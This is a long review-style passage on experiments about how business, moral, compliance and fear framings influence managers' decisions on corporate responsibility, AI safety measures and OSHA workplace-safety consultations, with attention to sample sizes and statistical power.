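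Research on the general public also raises doubts about fit. *Green and Good?* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 715 American adults read climate messages with one of five moral frames. Contrary to earlier work, the researchers found no evidence that messages did better when the frame matched the reader's own moral values, but a mismatch did lead people to rate the message as less effective. The experiment concerned individuals' values rather than a company's mission, so it doesn't replicate Mayer's surveys. It does suggest that choosing moral language carefully may help mainly by avoiding a mismatch.

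### Who believes the business case

Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Most Executives Believe in the Business Case for CSR* describes the common assumption that executives neglect social and environmental problems because nobody has convinced them that acting would be profitable. It applies this reasoning to safe working conditions as well as environmentally friendly products. This reasoning depends on executives doubting the business case, changing their minds when they see evidence, and then investing.

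Hafenbrädl and Waeger (2017), in *Ideology and the Micro-Foundations of CSR*, tested parts of this reasoning in four studies. They inferred people's beliefs from a game in which participants predicted a company's financial performance from information about its social performance. Someone who keeps predicting high profits for responsible companies presumably believes that responsibility is profitable, whatever they might say in a survey. In a 2015 conference paper, *With Strings Attached*, the two researchers reported using real data, with social ratings for 183 large companies.

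The researchers first studied 47 executives. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, those who saw the market economy as fair and legitimate, a view the researchers call fair market ideology, were more likely to believe the business case. The next two studies showed that this view caused the belief. IESE Business School's *Social responsibility* (2017) adds that people who studied business, economics or law are more likely to hold this view, and that executives generally believe in the business case. An employee who argues that responsible companies make more money may therefore be telling her manager something he already believes.

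In the fourth study, 105 managers and executives reported how willing they were to invest in CSR. Those with a fair market ideology believed more strongly in the business case, but they also felt less moral outrage about the problems CSR is supposed to address. The two effects cancelled out, so they were no more willing to invest than the other participants.

For example, the retailer's test prevents harm worth 1,080,000 to people outside the firm. Suppose a manager's faith in markets leads her to expect another 54,000 in savings, but also lowers the weight she gives to outsiders from 0.1 to 0.05. The test is then worth the same to her as before, because the lower weight reduces its value to her by 54,000.

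The study doesn't fully support the Stanford Social Innovation Review's conclusion that trying to convince company leaders that CSR pays may be a waste of time. Believing in the business case did push managers towards investing, but the same outlook that made them believe it also made them less outraged, and the two effects cancelled out. An employee who could show a manager the savings without making her feel any better about the harm might still make her more willing to invest. The fourth study also didn't give some managers a business case and withhold it from others, so it is evidence about people who already believe that responsibility pays, and doesn't show how hearing the argument would affect someone.

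Other researchers have sometimes cited these studies for more than they show. *Non-monetary narratives motivate businesses to engage with climate change* (Luederitz, Animesh and colleagues, 2023) cites Hafenbrädl and Waeger as evidence that managers doubt that sustainability pays, which is close to the opposite of the finding. *The business case for sustainability* (Schifeling and Etzion, 2024) cites Hafenbrädl and Waeger alongside Mayer's paper for the claim that the business case "is simply ineffective" at motivating action, although the business case did better in Mayer's only experiment.

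In his 2016 talk, Mayer also reported three studies of whether a company's stated reason for valuing diversity affected how its managers planned to hire. The business case had no direct effect overall, but it worked better than the moral case with white men and worse with women and members of racial minorities. If something similar happens with safety, an employee needs to know which kind of argument her manager responds to.

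### Trees or dollars

University of Waterloo's *A Dollar for a Tree or a Tree for a Dollar?* summarises a set of tree-planting experiments that give the clearest example of an argument whose effect depends on its audience. The researchers surveyed potential participants two weeks beforehand and selected those who were clearly for or against corporate social responsibility (CSR). In the main experiment, 34 undergraduates played a manager who could spend up to 1,000 experimental dollars on planting trees at a dollar each. Their choices had small but real consequences, because a tree-planting organisation received 1% of what they spent and they kept 1% of what they didn't.

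Some participants chose how many dollars to spend on planting trees, and others chose how many trees to plant. Each tree cost a dollar, so the questions were equivalent. This is equivalency framing, as in the disease experiment, so differences in the facts can't explain the results. Supporters of CSR planted 713 trees when the question was about trees and 545 when it was about dollars. The wording made no difference to opponents. The researchers repeated the experiment with 38 experienced managers, who imagined a budget of between 100,000 and 300,000 dollars. Supporters again spent more when the question was about trees.

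To test whether the word "trees" made people generous or the word "dollars" made them stingy, the researchers gave another 38 students, all supporters of CSR, a budget in company "credits", each worth a dollar. These students planted 593 trees, much closer to the dollar group's figure than to the tree group's. The researchers conclude that thinking about trees activates people's social values. But a credit is still a kind of money, so it may not be as neutral as they suppose.

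They also tried a version that named both trees and dollars. Students who completed the sentence "I want to plant ___ trees for $___" planted 711 trees, almost as many as when the question didn't mention money. Students planted fewer when the dollars came first. This is encouraging for safety staff, who can hardly avoid telling a manager what a test will cost. It may be enough to say first what the test does, such as checking 50,000 customer records, and then give the price.

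In the decision rule, the wording seems to have multiplied an existing weight, w. Doubling w from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 108,000 to the value of the retailer's test, but doubling a w of zero adds nothing. Such a frame would therefore be most useful with a manager who cares about customers but usually sees her decisions as budget items, and useless with one who doesn't care about customers.

These experiments were small, however. If the 34 students divided evenly between the two wordings and the two attitudes, there were only eight or nine in each combination. A comparison between groups that small can reliably detect only a difference of roughly one and a half standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on opponents. When a small study finds a significant effect, it also tends to overestimate its size. The participants were spending real money, but the 168 extra trees cost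 each of them only about $1.70, far less than the bonus a manager might lose by overspending.

### When leaders explain themselves to staff

So far, the arguments have come from people who want something from a manager. A manager who has approved a safety measure must also choose which reasons to give when she explains it to the people who will carry it out.

Van Zant and Moore (2015), in *Leaders' Use of Moral Justifications Increases Policy Support*, compared moral justifications with pragmatic ones, which refer to practical costs and benefits. The Association for Psychological Science's *CEOs Perceived as Moral Rally More Support* describes an experiment in which 252 people read about a chief executive who planned to give employees free healthy meals. Some read that the meals would improve employees' wellbeing, while others read that the meals would get employees to work longer hours and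 take fewer sick days. People who read the moral version supported the plan more and thought better of the chief executive's character.

The researchers argue that the result arises because people take a moral reason as a sign of good character and support what good people propose. In another experiment, they told 251 participants that the chief executive was either kind and caring or cruel and neglectful. People supported the kind executive's meals whichever reason they read. They also cared more about a leader's private motives than about the leader's public stance. A manager known for looking after people may therefore be free to talk about savings, while one without that reputation might not gain much from moral language her staff don't believe.

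This is not evidence that moral arguments persuade managers, because the participants were judging someone else's policy and had no budget to spend. The pragmatic reason was also unattractive, since few employees want to hear that lunch is meant to keep them at their desks. A pragmatic reason for testing an AI agent, such as fewer angry calls for staff to answer, would probably sound much better.

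In one experiment, participants read about a chief executive who promised a pay rise and then cancelled it because of unexpected economic difficulties. They were less outraged when the rise had been presented as fair than when it had been presented as a way to keep employees productive and loyal. If this carries over to safety, a company that announces a testing programme as a moral duty may face less outrage for cutting it later, so moral language could make a programme easier to abandon even if it helps the programme start.

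Research from the Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship, *Need to change employee behavior?* (2021), advises companies that employees may respond better to plain business reasons than to talk of saving the environment, which they may not believe is sincere. This agrees with Van Zant and Moore's results on private motives, because moral language depends on people trusting the speaker.

Some of the best evidence for a financial argument comes from real choices. In *Sustainable Behaviour at Work*, Decrinis, Freibichler and colleagues (2023) report a field experiment with 170 employees who were choosing vehicles at a German car company. The researchers tried to encourage them to choose electric cars with an emotional message, a message about social norms, or information about cost savings, delivered by email and in pop-up notifications. The emails increased the number of electric cars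 chosen, but the pop-ups had no significant effect. The savings message had the strongest and longest-lasting effect, though none of the effects lasted very long.

This experiment has an advantage over most of the others because the employees really ordered the cars. It also differs in ways that help the financial argument. The message about savings may have taught employees something new about the price of driving an electric car, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of thinking about money. Each employee was also choosing one car, not setting a policy for the firm. Decrinis and colleagues recommend emphasising savings where employees don't yet hold strong environmental beliefs. The tree experiments suggest the same, since talking about trees had no effect on people who opposed CSR.

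### From one participant to a boardroom

Luederitz and colleagues complain that research on climate messages usually relies on "novices in laboratory settings", and give Rode's and Hafenbrädl and Waeger's studies as examples. Calling the participants novices is unfair, since many were managers or executives, but the criticism of the settings is fairer. Apart from the car buyers and the tree planters, nobody in these experiments spent any money, and people who approved hypothetical investments didn't have to defend them to a finance department. Luederitz and colleagues ran their own trial on Facebook to get around this, and stories about money drew fewer clicks than other stories.

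It is unclear whether using imaginary money in an experiment favors the moral or the business argument. Participants can be generous without spending anything, which should favor the moral argument. But Mayer thinks that people role-playing managers become more hard-headed than real managers, which should favor the business argument. Finding out would require an experiment that offers the same choice with and without real money.

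The experiments also had each participant decide alone, while a large company's decision may go through several managers and a board. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why good sustainability proposals die in the boardroom* describes a typical meeting in which one director asks whether the problem is really the company's job, another asks why it should move before its competitors, and a third says the market is tired of "virtue signalling". The board then moves on to the next item. A good estimate of savings wouldn't have answered the first director's question, and a moral appeal would have sounded like virtue signalling to the third.

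Group decisions can magnify the effect of an argument or nearly erase it. On a hypothetical board of five that decides by majority, each director independently has a 50% chance of supporting a proposal. If a business case raises every director's chance to 60%, the board's chance of approving the proposal rises from 50% to 68%. But if it raises the chance to 60% for three directors and lowers it to 40% for the other two, as Mayer's diversity studies suggest an argument might, the board's chance rises only to 54%. Real directors also influence one another, so one director's strong objection can change other directors' votes.

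Schifeling and Etzion describe organisations as small political systems in which rival groups push for the projects they favour, sometimes regardless of profit. Opponents of a project can demand a business case for something that nobody can put a price on. This is a serious problem for precautions against rare accidents, because the employee proposing them has to estimate the cost of something that has never happened to the company. She seems unprepared if she refuses to give a figure, but her opponents can pick apart any figure she gives.

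Schifeling and Etzion also expect commitments based on a business case to be fragile, since a recession or a fall in sales can eliminate the expected return. Rode's participants answered a single online survey, so the study could not show whether those who heard about responsibility would have defended their investments any longer when money ran short.

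## Experiments on what managers are told about AI

When the retailer's employee warns her manager that an AI agent could mislead customers, she wants the manager to test it, but the manager could instead cancel it. Most experiments that give managers information about AI measure how much AI they plan to use, which is closer to cancelling than to testing. Using less AI prevents whatever harm the AI would have done, but someone still has to do the work, and people make mistakes too.

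### Laws in force and laws on the way

Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, surveyed 1,245 American managers in health care, retail and transport, all at businesses with at least 50 employees. Every manager first read that companies adopting AI early were already benefiting from it. A control group then read that executives would need to think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy. The others read about one of four kinds of law instead:

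- the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make firms report the effects of their AI systems to the government
- the plans of their own industry's regulator
- existing law, such as the law on negligence and job discrimination
- California's new privacy act

The table shows how each text changed managers' answers compared with the control group's. The safety figures are roughly in standard deviations.

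| Text | Business processes in which managers would use AI | Importance of safety | Share of AI budget for strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed general AI law | −0.55 | +0.24 | +3.0 points |
| Industry regulator | −0.39 (not significant) | +0.30 | +2.2 points (borderline) |
| Existing law | −0.62 | +0.25 | +2.7 points (borderline) |
| Privacy law | −0.44 | +0.19 | +0.4 points (not significant) |

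All four texts led managers to rate safety as more important, which fits practitioners' reports that regulation helps them gain support. The typical manager who read about a law rated safety as more important than roughly 58 to 62% of the control group did. The control text also mentioned safety, so mentioning it can't by itself explain the difference. The researchers compared each text with the control on five ethical issues, for 20 comparisons in all. Chance alone would make about one of these significant at the 5% level, but seven were, including all four for safety.

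*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), the later journal article, also reports increases for privacy, bias and transparency. In the working paper, the effect on bias was weak and appeared only among managers who had read about their industry's regulator.

The same managers planned to use less AI. Relative to the survey average of 3.4 business processes, the text about a general law cut planned use by about 16%, and the text about existing law cut it by about 18%. A compliance argument could therefore make the retailer's manager care more about safety but lead her to drop the agent rather than test it.

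Three of the texts mostly varied facts and expected incentives. For example, managers read that the Algorithmic Accountability Act would probably take effect in 2020, although Congress still hadn't passed it when the researchers wrote about the study for Brookings. The text about existing law came closer to framing, since it described duties that firms already had. It reduced planned AI use at least as much as the text about a new law did. Lee and colleagues suggest that managers hadn't been thinking about their liability. Some may never have known about it, in which case the text gave them new information.

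The texts had no clear effect on how much managers would spend on AI overall, but they changed how managers divided the money. On a budget of 100,000 dollars, managers who read the text about a general law put about 3,000 more into strategy and about 2,300 less into training employees to use AI. Cuéllar and colleagues describe strategy as including ethical issues, but the survey defined it only as AI strategy that suits the company's overall business strategy. None of the survey's six budget categories was for testing or other safety work. Less training might also mean more mistakes, so it is unclear whether the new budget would have made anyone safer.

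Retail managers reacted most strongly, cutting planned AI use by 23 to 28% depending on which text they read. Health care managers cut it by about 18% after reading about a general law, though that result was borderline, and transport managers didn't cut it at all. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers' own summary, suggests that transport managers were optimistic because their regulator was trying to remove barriers to AI.

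The text about that regulator described the agency as preferring voluntary guidance to rules that could stifle innovation, so it gave managers little reason to expect penalties. Yet transport managers who read it raised their rating of safety by 0.57, the largest increase for any text in any industry. Perhaps managers start to think about safety when they hear that a regulator is thinking about it, even if the regulator plans to do very little. But only about 50 transport managers read each text, so the size of this effect could easily be due to chance.

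Firms with revenue under $10 million cut planned AI use by 17 to 24%, while larger firms made smaller cuts that could be due to chance. For a small retailer that can't afford a compliance department, dropping the AI agent may be the cheapest way to obey the law.

### Warnings about bias

Dropping an AI system can also do harm. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz, 2020) reports two experiments, each with about 500 American adults who had management experience. Participants read about companies deciding whether to use AI to screen job applicants or borrowers. In both cases the AI treated groups unequally, but the research behind the cases had found that people treated them even more unequally.

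In the first experiment, a third of participants read a *Fortune* essay that presents bias in AI as inescapable. Another third read a *Harvard Business Review* essay arguing that algorithms can still be less biased than people, and the rest read neither. The *Fortune* essay lowered recommendations to adopt the AI by 0.28 standard deviations and made participants expect more lawsuits and bad publicity. The *Harvard Business Review* essay raised recommendations by 0.19 standard deviations and made lawsuits seem less likely.

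So a warning about bias pushed managers towards the more biased option. Cowgill and colleagues point out that human decisions are harder to audit, which means a firm that abandons AI may reduce its risk of being sued without treating applicants any more fairly.

Participants also had to imagine that the company had put six months of engineering work into reducing the bias. Even then, those who had read the *Fortune* essay recommended the AI less than those who had read no essay. That engineering work is a safety measure, but the researchers presented it as already done and didn't ask whether either essay would make a manager pay for it.

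The essays made different claims, so this experiment varied facts and arguments together. The second experiment came much closer to varying only the framing. Participants read an expert's report for or against the AI, and some received a version that repeated the same points in mathematical notation, used more scientific-looking typesetting, and presented the expert as a physicist rather than a sociologist. These changes lowered recommendations by 0.21 standard deviations when the report criticised the AI and raised them by 0.27 when it was favourable. The effects are about as large as those of the essays, so presenting a case as technical work might considerably help an employee with a sound safety argument, but it might also help a vendor with a bad product.

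Domin and Klawitter (2025), in *The Impact of AI Risk Scores on Business Managers' Ethical Decision-Making*, also varied how technical a warning looked. They analysed answers from 955 people with business management experience, who rated how likely they were to deploy an AI system. Some read that the system had "too much ethical risk", and others that it had "an AI risk score of 25%". People who saw the score said they were less likely to deploy it.

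This is closer to a decision about safety, because holding back a risky system is a precaution. It is surprising that the score was the better deterrent, since "too much" is already a verdict, while a manager has to decide for herself whether 25% is acceptable. The researchers asked people who had seen the score whether they had noticed it, and dropped participants who failed such checks. If that removed more careless readers from one group than from the other, it could have made the score look more effective than it was.

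### Good news and bad news

Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed about 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom one of three two-minute videos. One summarised research on how AI raises productivity, another summarised evidence that it displaces workers, and a control video gave general facts about AI companies. The main outcomes were the managers' plans for AI and for staffing.

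The video about displaced workers cut managers' intention to adopt AI by 0.40 standard deviations and their willingness to argue for it at work by 0.44. About two in three managers who watched it scored below the control group's average. The productivity video had no significant average effect, and the researchers can rule out one larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

Surprise explains this result at least as well as prospect theory, in which bad news weighs more than good. Before watching anything, more than 70% of the managers felt positive about AI, and only 13% expected it mainly to displace workers, so most already believed the message of the productivity video but not that of the other video. Among managers whose teams rarely used AI, for whom its message was news, the productivity video did raise willingness to argue for AI, by about 0.2 standard deviations. To tell the two explanations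 apart, researchers would need good and bad news that managers found equally surprising.

If surprise is the explanation, a business case for a safety measure should work best when it tells the manager something she doesn't know, perhaps how many hours her staff spend undoing bad refunds. Telling her that responsible companies prosper probably won't help much, since Hafenbrädl and Waeger found that executives generally believe this already.

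The displacement video seems to have reduced intended adoption mostly by changing what managers expected from AI. Lower expected benefits accounted for nearly 40% of the fall, and higher perceived risks for another 30%. However, managers reported these beliefs after the video, so those who had come to dislike AI in general might have given more negative answers to every question.

Managers who watched the displacement video also planned to employ fewer people, by about 0.2 standard deviations. They planned to use less AI as well, which would be unexpected if they saw it as a cheap substitute for workers. Cutting back on both resembles the rigidity that Dutton, Staw and Sandelands expected from organisations under threat. It also suggests that frightening managers about AI is a poor way to get a safety test approved, because managers who are cutting back overall may not want to pay for a new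 project.

### An AI employee or an AI tool

Human review is one of the most common safety measures for AI. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a label can weaken it. The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 857 completed an experiment, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to check up to five documents in which the researchers had planted errors. Human resources managers checked job descriptions, and finance managers checked budgets.

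A third of the managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Another third read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee. Managers in the same field all received the same documents.

Across all managers, calling the AI an employee had no significant effect on any main outcome. But 23% of those surveyed said their companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts, and these managers did worse when they thought an AI employee had written the drafts. Their score, which combines how many errors they caught with how many of their corrections were right, fell from 0.44 to about 0.37, or by roughly 16%.

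They also felt less responsible. When asked to divide 100 points of accountability for the documents, managers in this group gave themselves 51 points when the drafts came from a tool and about 42 when they came from an AI employee. The AI's share rose from 19 to about 27. But nobody can discipline or sue an AI system. One manager told the researchers that their company wouldn't give an AI a poor performance review or withhold its bonus.

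The share of these same managers who asked for a second reviewer rose from 50% to about 72%. This was often a good decision. The researchers paid managers for requesting a second review if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and penalised them for requesting one if they had caught most of the errors. In this group, the AI employee label made managers' requests match their performance better. The label shifted the work of checking to someone else, which may not have made the whole process less safe, provided that a second reviewer existed and read carefully.

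Describing the author as a human employee didn't have these effects, so the word "employee" can't be the whole explanation. The two AI descriptions also differed by more than that word. Managers read that they had "recently started using" the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, and they might reasonably check a new tool more carefully. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers checked Alex's work as carefully as the tool's.

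The small size of the group is a more serious problem. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at companies with AI agents on their charts, there were only about 60 for each label. Those companies tend to be larger, and more of them are in technology. Wiles and colleagues found that neither size nor industry produced the same pattern, but the companies may differ in other ways. The difference between the two kinds of company was only borderline significant for accountability, but the evidence was stronger for requests for a second review.

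A real cost also made managers in the experiment less likely to use a safety measure. In the comparison group, about 98% requested a second review when it was free, but only 45% did when a needless request would lose them money. Some of those who didn't request one probably thought they had caught most of the errors, so the cost doesn't explain the whole drop. Still, the drop is more than twice as large as the effect of the label, which appeared only in some companies.

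### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gave managers different reasons for adopting the same AI safety measure. *Making Sense of AI Ethics and Governance Investments*, a study of managers in several sectors, finds that some base their reasoning about AI governance on values and others on business goals, but it doesn't test which kind of argument persuades them. Ganapini and Butalid advise advocates to present AI ethics as a business advantage, but nobody appears to have tested this approach on AI safety.

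The closest study is *Motivating Transparent Communications about Bias in Healthcare Technology Development* (Tovmasyan, Liefgreen and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether short messages about fairness laws, or about the personal benefits of acting on one's values, could change people's motivation and intentions to be open about bias. Being open about bias is a safety practice, and an advocate might use arguments about law or benefits to promote it. But the messages about benefits concerned the person who speaks up rather than the firm, and people's intentions to speak up don't show whether a firm would adopt a safety measure.

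Some evidence suggests that a reminder can change technical work without an argument for why the work matters. In *Eliciting fairness via micro-ethics embedded interfaces for machine learning workflows*, some participants building models saw a notice when they selected sensitive information such as race or gender, followed by charts explaining the finished model. They used less of that information, and their models had smaller gaps between groups on a standard fairness measure. Cowgill and colleagues cite similar results from *Biased Programmers or Biased Data*, a 2020 field experiment by Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and four others. By their account, simple reminders about bias were among the most effective ways to get engineers to make a hiring algorithm fairer. However, the participants in both studies were already doing the work and didn't have to persuade anyone to pay for it.

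To test framing directly, researchers would offer many firms the same safety measure at the same price, with the same description of the faults it finds. They would randomly vary only the reason given for buying it, for example by using the five pitches for the retailer's test. They would count how many firms bought it, then return a year later to see whether those firms had fixed the faults and were still testing. If one pitch persuaded 20% of firms and another 25%, the researchers would need about 1,100 firms per pitch, or 5,500 for all five, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

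A regulator or a large cloud company could reach that many businesses using AI. The same design wouldn't work for the companies that build the most advanced models, because there are only a handful of them. Researchers could instead vary what individual executives and engineers at those companies read, but colleagues talk, and many would soon hear every version.

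## Field trials of safety and climate messages sent to businesses

In 2014 the research firm Abt Associates offered tens of thousands of American workplaces the same free safety measure, and randomly assigned the argument each one received for accepting it. The measure had nothing to do with AI. *Using Behavioral Insights to Market a Workplace Safety Program* (Juras, Gorman and Klerman, 2023) reports results from 97,182 establishments, which are individual worksites rather than whole companies. *The Effect of Marketing on Demand for OSHA's On-site Consultation Program*, by Juras, Minzner and colleagues, describes the same trial in much more detail.

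### A free visit from a safety consultant

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces workplace safety rules, runs a free, confidential consultation service for small and medium-sized businesses. A consultant walks through the factory or nursing home, points out hazards and recommends improvements, but can't issue fines. Employers must correct serious hazards by an agreed date. The consultant must report any who don't to OSHA's enforcement staff, though state officials said this was extremely rare. As a small reward for taking part, employers can put off a routine inspection while the consultation is under way.

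The service had short waiting lists, so it was unclear whether many more employers wanted it. Mendeloff and colleagues wrote in 2006 that demand rose sharply only when employers thought an inspection had become much more likely. Juras and Klerman (2014), in *Getting inside the Black Box*, suggest that managers may also stay away because they suspect the agency is tricking them into an inspection.

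A behavioural science consultancy, Applied Research and Consulting, designed three new messages for the trial:

- "Safety Pays" was a business case. It linked the visit to financial gains and avoided costs.
- The fear message warned that violations could get a workplace shut down, and presented the visit as a way to prevent that. This is largely a compliance argument.
- The autonomy message aimed to make employers feel competent and in control, on the theory that people act most reliably on their own motives.

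The designers wrote the messages in three formats: a conversation in text-message bubbles, a list of myths and facts, and a description that asked readers to picture themselves going through the process. OSHA dropped the version that put the fear message into a conversation, which left eight new brochures. Adding OSHA's standard brochure made nine. Each was sent either by post alone or by post with follow-up emails, making 18 marketing packages. Each establishment in the treatment groups received the same brochure in April, May and June, while a control group of 66,330 received nothing from the researchers.

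The table shows how many establishments requested a visit within six months. The 95% intervals follow from the standard errors in the full report.

| Brochure | Requested a visit | Increase over no brochure | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05% | | |
| OSHA's standard brochure | 1.96% | 0.90 points | 0.62 to 1.18 |
| Autonomy | 2.02% | 0.97 points | 0.67 to 1.27 |
| Fear of being shut down | 1.93% | 0.87 points | 0.48 to 1.26 |
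| Safety Pays | 2.14% | 1.09 points | 0.79 to 1.39 |
| All three new messages together | 2.03% | 0.98 points | 0.77 to 1.19 |

Every brochure roughly doubled requests. Safety Pays did best, but if the three new messages worked equally well, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about two times in three.

### How large a difference the trial could have missed

The trial by Juras and colleagues was very large, but few establishments requested a visit, so it measured the differences between messages much less precisely than the effect of sending a brochure at all. Their conclusion that "the content of these marketing messages does not matter" is therefore too strong.

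In the main analysis, 9,256 establishments received Safety Pays and 6,203 received the fear message. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 percentage points, such as 1.9% against 2.6%, but only about a one in four chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points. The results are compatible with a request rate for Safety Pays anywhere from about 0.25 points lower than for the fear message to about 0.7 points higher. Since a typical brochure added only about one point, Safety Pays could have worked a third better than the fear message and the difference could easily have gone undetected.

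A difference of that size would matter to an agency with a fixed budget. Printing and postage cost $2.78 per establishment, or about $278 for each additional request. If a brochure raised the request rate by 1.3 percentage points instead of 1.0, each additional request would cost about $214.

The trial gives strong evidence that brochures making each of these arguments increased requests, because all the intervals are well above zero. Sending a brochure mattered more than which one was sent. Juras and colleagues predicted how many extra requests OSHA would get by mailing each package to the whole control group. The best package, a Safety Pays conversation sent by post alone, would bring in about 780, and the worst, a fear brochure with emails, about 537.

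Those predictions allow for luck, which had a large effect on the 18 separate results. The Safety Pays conversation raised requests by 1.74 points when sent by post alone, but by only 0.70 points when emails followed. Emails made no difference across the whole trial, so luck probably explains much of that gap. To allow for this, the researchers moved each package's result towards what its message, format and delivery method had achieved elsewhere in the trial. The predicted effects then ranged only from 0.81 to 1.18 points. A smaller study that tested just one business-case brochure could have made the business case look like either the best argument available or one of the worst.

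### Why the brochures worked about equally well

One explanation is that some employers already wanted a visit but had never heard of the service or had forgotten about it. If so, any brochure with a phone number would have been enough to prompt a request. Among establishments with no request in the previous five years, the brochures nearly tripled the request rate, from 0.51% to 1.41%, and these establishments made 85% of the additional requests. Many of them probably had not known that the service existed.

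But the brochures also raised the request rate among establishments that had asked for a visit in the previous five years, from 7.19% to 8.95%, about twice the percentage-point increase among other establishments. Unless the manager had changed, someone at these establishments already knew about the service, so the brochure was probably a reminder.

The timing of the requests also fits this explanation. The brochures added about a quarter of a point in each of the first three months, when they were arriving, and much less in the next three. Requests in the later months didn't fall below the control group's, which suggests that the brochures led to new requests rather than just earlier ones. Every establishment in the marketing group was sent three copies, so the trial can't show whether the second and third were necessary.

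The arguments may also have been more alike than their labels suggest. Safety Pays expanded on a theme already in some of OSHA's literature. A later edition of the agency's standard brochure, OSHA's *On-Site Consultation Program* (2019), lists "Save Money" as the first benefit of a visit, says that each avoided injury saves about $8,500, and quotes a company vice president whose insurance premiums fell by half. If the 2014 edition was similar, both it and Safety Pays made a business case.

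Every brochure came with a cover letter from the head of OSHA, which may have had more influence than the brochure itself. One chapter of the full report says the letter's text was matched to each brochure's message and format, but another says everyone received the same letter. If everyone did, a friendly official letter could have obscured the differences between the brochures. Many managers may also have looked only at the agency's name and the phone number, without reading the argument.

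OSHA also decided not to test a fourth message the consultancy had proposed, which would have addressed employers' worries about the visit itself, including the small risk that it could lead to enforcement. If managers suspect a trick, that message might have been the most useful. However, the myth-and-fact brochures, which corrected false beliefs about the service, did no better than the other formats.

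Different arguments might also have appealed to different employers, leaving the average unchanged. In Mayer's studies of diversity programmes, the business case worked better on some managers than on others. Juras and colleagues found no sign that the messages worked differently across the trial's three industry groups. But employers within an industry can differ too, and they didn't test whether each message attracted a different kind of establishment.

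None of the brochures focused solely on protecting workers. The fear message was about what could happen to the business, not about an employee losing a hand in a press. So the trial compared a business case, a compliance argument and an appeal to the employer's sense of control, but included no pure risk argument or moral argument.

In a summary of the 2023 article, Abt says it "seems certain" that brochures are the wrong medium for emotional appeals of this kind. But Juras and colleagues tested only brochures and emails, so they can't know whether the argument would have had more effect in a phone call or a visit. The retailer's employee, unlike an agency sending out leaflets, can talk to her manager and answer questions.

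### From a request to a safer workplace

Requesting a visit takes more commitment than clicking on a link, because the employer agrees to fix whatever serious hazards the consultant finds. But employers withdraw about 7% of requests before the first visit, and the researchers couldn't count completed visits because many took place after the trial ended. They also didn't measure whether employers installed machine guards or whether fewer workers got hurt.

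Because the visit was free, the trial also couldn't show whether an argument makes managers more willing to spend money. In the online experiment by Rode and colleagues, the business case reduced willingness to invest when an investment lost money and didn't improve the company's reputation. Requesting a free visit involves no such sacrifice, so an argument could attract as many requests as any other and still leave managers less willing to pay for repairs that don't save them money.

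Research on energy efficiency suggests that many businesses turn down energy-saving projects even after seeing estimates of the savings. The US Department of Energy offers small and medium-sized manufacturers free energy assessments, which recommend projects and estimate what each would cost and save. In 2004 Soren Anderson and Richard Newell found that plants had adopted only about half of the recommended projects. Managers responded about 40% more strongly to a project's initial cost than to its annual savings, and they typically wanted their money back within a year or two.

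The study shows that owners who have invited an expert in and received a business case written for their own plant still turn down many of the projects. For the retailer's employee, it also suggests that cutting the price of the test may help more than promising equally large savings later. The study didn't vary the assessors' arguments, so it doesn't test framing.

### Warnings about inspections

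For years, OSHA also made a much more direct threat, writing to workplaces with high injury rates to tell them that their rates were above average and that inspectors might visit. The letter encouraged smaller employers to ask for a consultation. Juras, Honnef and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of the OSHA On-site Consultation Program (OSC)*, used an existing experiment to estimate the letter's effect. Of 7,888 workplaces with especially high injury rates, 7,048 had been randomly assigned to receive the letter in 2011 and 840 to receive nothing.

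Among the small and medium-sized workplaces, 10.6% of those assigned the letter requested a consultation within a year, compared with 8.8% of the others, a difference of 1.9 points before the percentages were rounded. The reported p-value of 0.074 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 4.0 points, so the letter may have had no effect or an effect considerably larger than the estimate.

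Even if the increase is real, framing didn't cause it. The letter gave each employer a fact about its own workplace, which some may not have known. It also made an inspection seem more likely, which made doing nothing riskier. And it gave employers a tactical reason to request a consultation, which could delay the inspectors. The study can't separate these three reasons. Some workplaces that received the letter were also assigned an inspection, while the control group was assigned neither, so inspectors' visits may have prompted some of the requests.

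The fear brochure was much less specific. It warned employers that violations could close a workplace, but it didn't say that their own workplace had a bad record or was likely to be inspected.

In the 2014 trial, Abt also sent brochures to some of the workplaces that had received a warning letter the year before, and analysed these 4,840 workplaces separately. Requests rose from 4.89% to 5.68%, but the interval for the increase was about −0.5 to 2.1 percentage points, so the brochures may have added nothing to the earlier warning or may have worked as well as they did elsewhere. Safety Pays again had the largest estimated effect of the three new messages, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

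### Clearer letters and reminders

Another OSHA trial kept the penalties the same but made them easier to deal with. When inspectors find violations, the agency sends the employer a citation, usually with a fine. Deutsch, Chojnacki and colleagues (2016) report in *New OSHA Citation Process Helps Employers be More Responsive* that OSHA issued citations in about 25,000 cases in the 2013 fiscal year and sent about 22% of those cases to debt collection. In three-quarters of the cases sent to collection, the employer had never responded.

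The researchers redesigned the citation process. Inspectors left a handout explaining what would happen next, and the citation came with a clearer cover letter that listed the employer's options. A postcard and a phone call followed as reminders, and all the materials were available in Spanish. Mathematica, the research firm that ran the trial with the behavioural design group ideas42, describes the changes as remedies for complexity, limited attention and procrastination, and the changes did not give employers a new reason to obey the law.

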